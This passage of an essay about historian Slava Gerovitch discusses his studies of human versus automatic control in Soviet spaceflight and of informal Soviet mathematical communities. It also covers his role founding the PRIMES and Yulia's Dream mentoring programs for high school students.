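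Waiting for permission to steer by hand could ruin a mission. In October 1969, the automatic approach system of Soyuz 8 failed about 1,000 meters from Soyuz 7. The crew asked the ground for manual control, and while they waited, the ships drifted 3,000 meters apart. Gerovitch concludes from such cases that the contest over control was really between people on the ground and people on board.

The engineers did have evidence for their position. Manual dockings failed on Soyuz 3 in 1968 and Soyuz 25 in 1977, after which mission planners made automatic docking the standard. Gerovitch attributes much of the trouble to poor simulators. The Soyuz 25 crew, for example, mistook the docking port for the bottom of the station because they had never seen it from that angle in training. He is probably right about the simulators, but after two such failures an engineer could prefer automatic docking without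 wanting more power.

Gerovitch warns against describing the Soviet space program as totally automated. The Soviet lunar lander had to weigh about a third as much as the American one, so its designers gave the cosmonaut far more to do, including choosing the landing site. Mishin later reduced these tasks. Gerovitch suspects that Mishin wanted his own engineers, who had less training than the pilots, to be able to compete for the flight. Because the Americans had similar quarrels, Gerovitch rejects the idea of fixed national styles in engineering.

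### Two books from the same interviews

Gerovitch's interviews for this research led to two books. *Voices of the Soviet Space Program* (2014) prints thirteen of the interviews, recorded between 2002 and 2010. He told Sivkov that he wanted a representative selection, because readers know the cosmonauts and the chief designers but not the ordinary engineers or the doctors. Gerovitch's page on the book lists two military officers, six engineers, a psychiatrist and four people who trained as cosmonauts, of whom only Vladimir Shatalov went to space.

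Gerovitch also chose engineers from rival design bureaus. Anatoliy Daron gives the engine designer Valentin Glushko's side of the quarrel with Korolev. Nikita Khrushchev's son Sergei worked for Vladimir Chelomei, Korolev's main competitor, and his account suggests that the two bureaus differed partly because one came from aviation and the other from rocketry. Gerovitch had rejected a similar explanation for Vostok, though that one concerned a single bureau.

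Gerovitch found people from the space program harder to interview than the cyberneticians, who had talked for hours. They often paused to consider whether they were allowed to say something, and they told him what he could record or publish. Jonathan Coopersmith, who reviewed both books for *Isis* in 2016, noted that Gerovitch had found his interviewees through friends of friends, whereas NASA's oral history project was comprehensive. The interviewees did many kinds of work, but because of how he found them, they can't be treated as a representative sample.

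In *Soviet Space Mythologies* (2015), Gerovitch asks why people told the stories they did. In *Why Are We Telling Lies?* (2011), an earlier version of the book's first chapter, he uses "myth" to mean a story that helps a group define itself, whether or not it is true. In the official Soviet myth, flawless cosmonauts flew perfect missions with technology that never failed. Secrecy left gaps in what the public knew, and propaganda helped to fill them. When Shatalov climbed out of his capsule in January 1969, someone shouted at him to get back in because the cameraman wasn't ready. He then came out again, smiling and waving.

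The official image also reversed the program's hierarchy. The identities of the engineers who made the decisions were secret, while the public saw the cosmonauts, who had little control over their ships, as bold pilots. In private, both groups passed on "true stories" about what had happened. Gerovitch calls these counter-myths because they contradicted the official version but were just as important to each group's self-image.

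Valentina Ponomareva, who trained for the first woman's flight and later became a historian, noticed that the axes of Vostok's hand controller were arranged differently from those in an aircraft. The designers were aviation specialists who had changed the arrangement because a cosmonaut was positioned differently from a pilot. But her fellow cosmonauts told her that "artillerymen" had built the controller, a story that reflected their feeling that they were aviators at the mercy of people who didn't understand flying.

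Gerovitch supports this account with psychological research according to which people rebuild a memory each time they recall it. He traces the idea to Frederic Bartlett, whose experiments he had used earlier to explain the press campaign against Wiener. When veterans have told each other a story for thirty years, the retelling may therefore have shaped it more than the event did.

### Two versions of Soyuz 15

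In August 1974 Soyuz 15 approached the space station Salyut 3 under automatic control. The system registered the wrong distance and accelerated the ship when it should have slowed it, and the ship nearly hit the station. A second automatic attempt ended in another dangerous flyby. The crew proposed docking manually, but ground control refused because too little propellant was left, and the crew returned without docking.

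The engineers said that the cosmonauts should have recognized the malfunction at once and taken over. The officials in charge of training replied that this failure was not on the list of emergencies and that nobody had prepared the crew for it. Each side was defending its own work. A Soyuz was due to dock with an American Apollo the following year, and the Americans wanted an explanation. Admitting that the docking system was at fault would have been awkward, so the Soviet authorities blamed the crew. Both cosmonauts received official reprimands and never flew again.

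In his 2006 article, Gerovitch blames the way the engineers had divided the work. They had made the crew passive observers and then expected them to take over within moments. He gave Sivkov a different explanation, the rivalry between design bureaus. Korolev's bureau had designed the ship and Chelomei's the station, and Gerovitch says that such pairings often failed to dock. The 2006 explanation is more convincing, because an automatic approach had also failed on Soyuz 8, when both ships came from Korolev's bureau.

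### "In fact"

Sivkov noticed that Gerovitch answers one myth with another but still often writes "in fact". For example, Gerovitch's book says that Valentina Tereshkova, the first woman in space, was in fact nauseous during her flight. Sivkov asked what entitles a historian to say this if there are only versions of events.

Gerovitch replied that there may be no absolute truth but there certainly is absolute falsehood, and that he uses "in fact" where someone has deliberately distorted what happened. He also said that a historian's task is less to refute a myth than to uncover what it is based on. Systematic distortions are useful evidence because they show what a group takes for granted.

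Gerovitch's practice is broader than the rule he gave Sivkov. He corrected the cosmonauts who blamed artillerymen for the hand controller, even though they were not lying. He was right to do so, because a historian can find out who designed a controller. A better defense than the one he offered is that his definition of myth leaves open whether a story is true, so he can establish that separately and then ask why people preferred their version.

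### Should machines count as actors?

Sivkov suggested that Gerovitch's story lacks the symmetry between people and machines that Latour had called for, because the engineers in it reduce the cosmonaut to a cog and the pilots allow the machine no independence. He gave the example of Yuri Usachev, a cosmonaut worn out by false alarms on the International Space Station. One morning Usachev promised the station that he would love it as the previous crew had, and asked it to work with him. Usachev said it ran normally after that.

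Gerovitch answered that the talk was mainly therapy for Usachev. A calmer person may handle the equipment more gently, and it may well work better as a result. He described a machine as a "clot" of human relations, a phrase he took from Marxism. He argued that calling it an actor hides the people who matter, its designers and the people who have to use it. Cosmonauts may grow attached to a ship because their lives depend on it, while designers build it to a specification and hand it over.

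The relations between designers and users explain most of Gerovitch's cases. The automatic orientation system of Voskhod 2 shut down before the descent because of an error in a mathematical model for which the designers were responsible. The lunar lander is harder to explain this way. Its cosmonaut gained control because the rocket could lift only a limited weight, not because any group had won an argument. Historians can say this without calling the rocket an actor, but they have to consider physical limits as well as the relations between designers and users.

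### Reception

On his own web pages, Gerovitch quotes only favorable extracts from reviews. In *Quest*, a journal of spaceflight history, Roshanna Sylvester praised the questioning in *Voices* and the trust between Gerovitch and his interviewees. Matthias Schwartz pointed out that many archives remain closed, so such memories are often the only source. Schwartz also reviewed *Soviet Space Mythologies* and credited Gerovitch as the first to examine the relationship between human and machine in depth.

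Stephen Brain, in the *Journal of Modern History*, read the second book as a small-scale portrait of Bolshevism as a "failed intellectual project". Gerovitch's evidence supports a less sweeping conclusion. He suggests that the paradox of disciplined initiative may apply to Soviet government in general, but he also shows Soviet engineers changing their approach from one spacecraft to the next.

*Soviet Space Mythologies* won the 2021 Gardner-Lasser award for aerospace history from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Mindell won it in 2013 for *Digital Apollo*.

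The Moscow publisher New Literary Observer released a Russian translation in 2024. The last chapter is about Russia after communism, where advertisers borrow Soviet space symbols and Gagarin's flight is one of the few parts of the Soviet past that people can be proud of without reservation. Andrei Rogatchevski, reviewing the English edition, wrote that space mythology had "acquired a new lease of life" in post-communist Russia.

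## Soviet mathematics and the PRIMES program

Gerovitch was a lecturer in the mathematics department and, from 2009 to 2013, also a visiting scholar there, so he could study mathematicians while working among them. From 2010, the National Science Foundation funded his project on the culture of abstract algebra, which examined the languages and working styles of specialists in representation theory. This field studies abstract structures, such as groups of symmetries, by representing their elements as matrices.

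Pavel Etingof, a professor in the department who had studied in Kyiv, was writing a textbook on the same subject with several coauthors. *Introduction to Representation Theory* appeared in 2011 with historical interludes by Gerovitch, including one on William Rowan Hamilton's mathematics, metaphysics and poetry and another on category theory, which mathematicians jokingly call "general abstract nonsense". This shared interest probably explains how a historian found a place among mathematicians. It may also have led him to his next subject, because Israel Gelfand, who made major contributions to representation theory, ran the best-known mathematics seminar in Moscow.

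Gerovitch later became a senior lecturer. MIT lists Cultural History of Mathematics as his most recent course, but much of his work is administrative. From 2012 to 2021 he directed the department's side of the Research Science Institute (RSI), a summer program for high school students, and ran research and reading programs for undergraduates.

### A parallel social infrastructure

Russian mathematicians remember the 1950s to the early 1980s as a golden age, although they could seldom travel abroad, had little access to foreign literature and taught an outdated curriculum. Officials also kept many talented people, especially Jews and political dissidents, out of the best institutions. In *Parallel Worlds*, Gerovitch (2013) attributes the mathematicians' success to what he calls a parallel social infrastructure, the informal seminars, courses, schools and jobs that they used to work around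 official restrictions.

Soviet children could join free after-school mathematics groups known as circles, take a correspondence course or attend a specialized mathematics school. Young people whom the leading universities had turned away could take free evening courses, and researchers who could not get academic posts found jobs in computing centers and applied institutes. Open seminars brought all these people together.

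*Creative Discomfort* (Gerovitch 2016) is about Gelfand's seminar, which met on Monday evenings at Moscow University from 1943 to 1989. Gelfand had never finished high school. His work on the hydrogen bomb gave him influence, but regulations barred him from the university's faculty, so he used a minor post as an adjunct lecturer to keep the seminar legitimate. The seminar was open to anyone, but guards tried to keep outsiders out of the building. Visitors got in by flashing a pass that looked like the real one, climbing the fence or running up the stairs, since the guards rarely chased anyone to the 14th floor.

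Gelfand often arrived late to his seminar, sometimes by two hours, and people from different institutions spent the time exchanging results in the corridor. He might then replace the announced speaker, and he interrupted whoever spoke. He picked a "trial listener", often a gifted high school student, and asked whether the last point was clear. A listener who said yes had to explain it at the blackboard. A teenager could end up correcting senior mathematicians, and Gerovitch argues that the seminar gave people a way to earn a reputation independent of official rank.

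Gerovitch sees nearly all of Gelfand's rude habits as useful. In his account, the delays created a meeting place and the interruptions kept people awake. He is right to leave open whether Gelfand planned any of this, because almost any habit of a successful teacher can look useful in retrospect. Some people stopped coming because they never got to hear the speaker. Those who stayed are more likely to have written fond memoirs, though even some of them complained of cruelty.

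Mathematicians also did research at home. In *The Kitchen and the Dacha* (2024), Gerovitch describes how Gelfand, who could not receive students at his restricted defense institute, had four coauthors work in his apartment, three in the rooms and one in the kitchen, and went from one to the next. In summer, mathematicians rented dachas (country cottages) near one another. Andrei Zelevinsky, Vladimir Retakh and Boris Feigin worked together at Kratovo, outside Moscow. Their paid jobs were at an earth science institute, at an institute for industrial buildings, and in software.

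Gerovitch's best evidence that these arrangements mattered is the teaching of Ilya Piatetski-Shapiro, who had lost his university post after signing a political protest letter. Grigory Margulis and Vladimir Drinfeld both learned from him and later won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. But the 2013 claim that Soviet mathematics thrived because of the parallel infrastructure is too strong. Some of the best mathematicians held official chairs, and the informal world depended on official rooms, salaries and patrons. By 2024 Gerovitch was describing a "tense co-dependency" between the two systems, which fits his evidence better.

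He also describes the arrangement's drawbacks. People could join a private circle only by invitation, and students who relied on Gelfand for jobs struggled to set their own research agenda. Wives often provided the hospitality for meetings at home but were left out of the conversation. Margulis told him that circles tend to degenerate as they close themselves off from newcomers.

The specialized schools had official standing but created a similar problem for the state. In "We Teach Them to Be Free" (2019), Gerovitch argues that the schools had to both cultivate exceptional students and discipline them for state service. The close communities that formed there subtly undermined the aim of producing a loyal intelligentsia.

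### Ninety interviews

Gerovitch told Sivkov in 2023 that he had recorded about 90 interviews for the mathematics project, roughly six times as many as for the book on cybernetics. He said interviews had made up a larger share of his sources with each project. Conversations in kitchens left no archival record, while the dispute over cybernetics had left articles, letters and committee records.

Archives preserve some of the informal world, mainly where its participants got into trouble. In 1956 the mathematician Aleksei Liapunov held a study group on genetics at home for his daughters, and the minutes of a Party meeting record his director reprimanding him for it. A historian with only such minutes would know very little about the evenings that led to no reprimand.

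Gerovitch checks the memories where he can. People recalled seminar audiences of 200 or even 300, but the room had twelve rows of eleven seats and a few extra chairs. The Leningrad mathematician Anatolii Vershik said that an American visitor, Paul Halmos, had written in his memoirs about Russians who would talk only while walking in the street. Gerovitch found no such passage and learned that Halmos had told Vershik this privately. As in his work on the cosmonauts, Gerovitch treats recurring stories as evidence of how a community sees itself.

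The American mathematician Robert MacPherson, who visited Moscow repeatedly from the 1970s, called the kitchen gatherings a paradise, and Gerovitch used the remark in the title of a 2013 talk. Most of MacPherson's hosts could not leave the country, and Gerovitch titled a 2023 talk in Barcelona on their informal foreign contacts "We live in a prison". In November 2025 he spoke at Rutgers and Princeton on American debates of the 1970s about the situation in Soviet mathematics, and asked whether academic boycotts are productive. One argument against them, based on his own research, is that foreign visitors connected people whom Soviet institutions excluded to world mathematics, so a boycott could have hurt the people it was meant to help.

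### A year in PRIMES

In 2010 Gerovitch and Etingof founded PRIMES, the Program for Research in Mathematics, Engineering and Science, which gives high school students a year of free mentored research. The program began in January 2011 with 21 students from the Boston area. Gerovitch directs it, Etingof is chief research advisor, and the mathematician Tanya Khovanova is head mentor.

Etingof, Gerovitch and Khovanova explained the design of PRIMES in *Mathematical Research in High School*, published in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2015. They wrote that the most important part of an application is a set of problems that students have about two months to solve. Some of the problems may puzzle a professor at first sight. Students can consult books and return to a problem for days, which resembles research more than a timed competition does.

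Successful applicants spend January on background reading. In spring they meet their mentor, usually a graduate student, every week for at least an hour and a half, and in May they present unfinished work at a conference. They work more independently over the summer and write a paper in the fall. Mentors earn some extra pay, and because they often propose problems from their own research, they can also gain a joint publication.

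Finding the problems is one of the hardest parts of running the program. Etingof wants a project to have easy first steps and several related questions, so that a student who gets stuck can switch. He also likes it to include a part that students can explore by computer, because many program well long before they know the theory. A good student should have something new to present within months. These conditions favor discrete mathematics, which needs less preparation than most fields, although applicants tend to ask for number theory.

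One project studied a puzzle in which, every day, each Martian gives one peso to each of his friends if he has enough to pay them all. The total amount of money never changes, so the pattern of payments must eventually repeat, but it isn't obvious which repeating patterns can occur. Ziv Scully and his mentors found a complete description of them.

Joseph Zurier, an eleventh grader from Rhode Island, studied how many joints a given number of lines in space, L, can form. A joint is a point where three lines that are not all in one plane meet. One way to make joints is to choose k planes at random, since two planes meet in a line and three in a joint. This gives k(k−1)/2 lines and k(k−1)(k−2)/6 joints, which for large k is about 0.47 × L^1.5 joints. Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved that the number of joints can never exceed some constant times L^1.5, and Guth showed that the constant can be 10.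 In 2014 Zurier proved that any constant above 4/3 is enough.

By the end of 2025, students had completed 659 projects. MIT PRIMES's *PRIMES Cumulative Report* (2026) lists 487 papers posted online and 102 published. It also lists many science prizes, but these are weaker evidence of the quality of the teaching, because PRIMES selects students who were likely to do well anyway. Five of the six members of the American team at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad came from PRIMES.

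In 2026, 81 students are doing research, 73 in mathematics and eight in computational biology. The program stopped admitting computer science students in 2025. Applicants must now be tenth or eleventh graders living in the United States.

Artificial intelligence has also changed the program. MIT PRIMES's *How to Apply* explains that AI models can now produce results at the level of professional mathematicians, so research output alone may no longer show how strong a mathematician is. Applicants may use AI on the entrance problems if they name the model, give their prompts and rewrite the solution in their own style. Shortlisted applicants then answer questions about their solutions in an interview.

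In response, the program is putting more weight on reading groups, in which students study advanced mathematical literature with guidance. These groups already included 40 percent of the local mathematics students in 2015, but Etingof presented them at the time mainly as preparation for research. Gerovitch had also called publications a more important measure of success than prizes, but by the program's current reasoning, publications have lost some of their value as a measure.

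### Reaching other students

The founders added sections for students the main program did not reach. PRIMES Circle (2013) lets local high school students study advanced topics in small groups with MIT undergraduates, and it has 34 members in 2026. MathROOTS (2015) is a free summer camp at MIT that lasts about two weeks. The founders originally described both as ways to make mathematics more diverse, and MathROOTS was for students from underrepresented backgrounds. MIT PRIMES now describes MathROOTS participants as "high-potential" students.

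CrowdMath, which began in 2016 with the education company Art of Problem Solving, does not select its participants. High school and college students anywhere in the world can work together online on an open problem for a year. PRIMES also sends applicants from abroad to CrowdMath.

Khovanova runs PRIMES STEP for grades seven to nine. In a conversation with Gerovitch in *PRIMES STEP Experience* (2026), she recalls that she first feared research would be impossible at that age. She made research a group activity so that a project would survive if one child lost interest, and devoted much of the program to a mathematics club. Her students have published on card games, coin weighing and a connection between Sudoku and the problem of forming stable pairs.

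### PRIMES and the Soviet circles

PRIMES can look like a Soviet mathematics circle moved to MIT. Etingof attended a specialized school in Kyiv, and Khovanova was once a trial listener at Gelfand's seminar. She recalled that Gelfand called her a fool whatever she answered, but she admired him for making sure that at least he understood everything. Etingof tells applicants that mathematics is a "way of life", the same phrase Gerovitch uses for the Soviet mathematical community.

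But the founders have named a different model. Etingof told MIT News in October 2011 that PRIMES drew on the department's long experience of supervising research at RSI. The 2015 article likewise compares PRIMES with American summer programs and argues that a few weeks are too short for research at a natural pace.

Khovanova sometimes pretends to forget what comes next so that her students will help. This resembles Gelfand's famous habit of pretending not to understand, but she says she learned it from the English mathematician John Conway. Her classroom is also gentler than Gelfand's. She sticks gold stars on her own forehead when students have good ideas, and teaches them not to shout out answers before others have had time to think.

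The Soviet circles and seminars made up for institutions that shut people out, whereas PRIMES belongs to a leading university, publishes its admission rules and has had government funding. PRIMES also expects students to produce new results, while the circles gave children advanced instruction. STEP is closer to a circle because much of it is a club.

The idea that Gerovitch's historical research directly influenced the design of PRIMES is therefore an inference, and a weak one, because he helped found the program in 2010, three years before he published the argument about parallel infrastructure. The influence may have run as much the other way, with his work alongside Etingof and Khovanova shaping his view of Soviet mathematics.

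The connection is much clearer in Yulia's Dream, which Gerovitch and Etingof started in 2022 with the mathematician Dmytro Matvieievskyi after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It offers Ukrainian high school students free, mentored reading and research projects over Zoom. It is named in honor of Yulia Zdanovska, a 21-year-old mathematician and teacher who was killed by a Russian missile in Kharkiv.

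Gerovitch, whose parents came from Ukraine, explained the program to Li and Moroz (*Yulia's Dream*, 2026) by pointing to the specialized schools that Kyiv and Kharkiv have had for at least 70 years. He said the schools gave students a like-minded community as well as a place to study mathematics, and that he wanted to "reestablish this pipeline of mathematical talent for Ukraine." Here he does connect his teaching to a Soviet-era institution, but he presents it as a Ukrainian tradition that the war has disrupted.

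More than 250 students applied in the first year, and the program admitted 48. One applied while a Russian tank was parked at his home, and the organizers accepted him even though he had not solved every entrance problem. For 2025–2026, the program had 26 applicants for 13 places. Many families have left for countries with their own advanced programs, and the organizers say that a shortage of qualified applicants now limits admissions more than a shortage of mentors.

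Yulia's Dream could reach more people by teaching easier material, but Matvieievskyi says that students without experience of proofs would struggle even with its most basic books, and Gerovitch says that other organizations are better equipped to serve a wider group. This is a reasonable division of work, but it leaves the program dependent on the schools it is trying to support, since they prepare the students it can admit.
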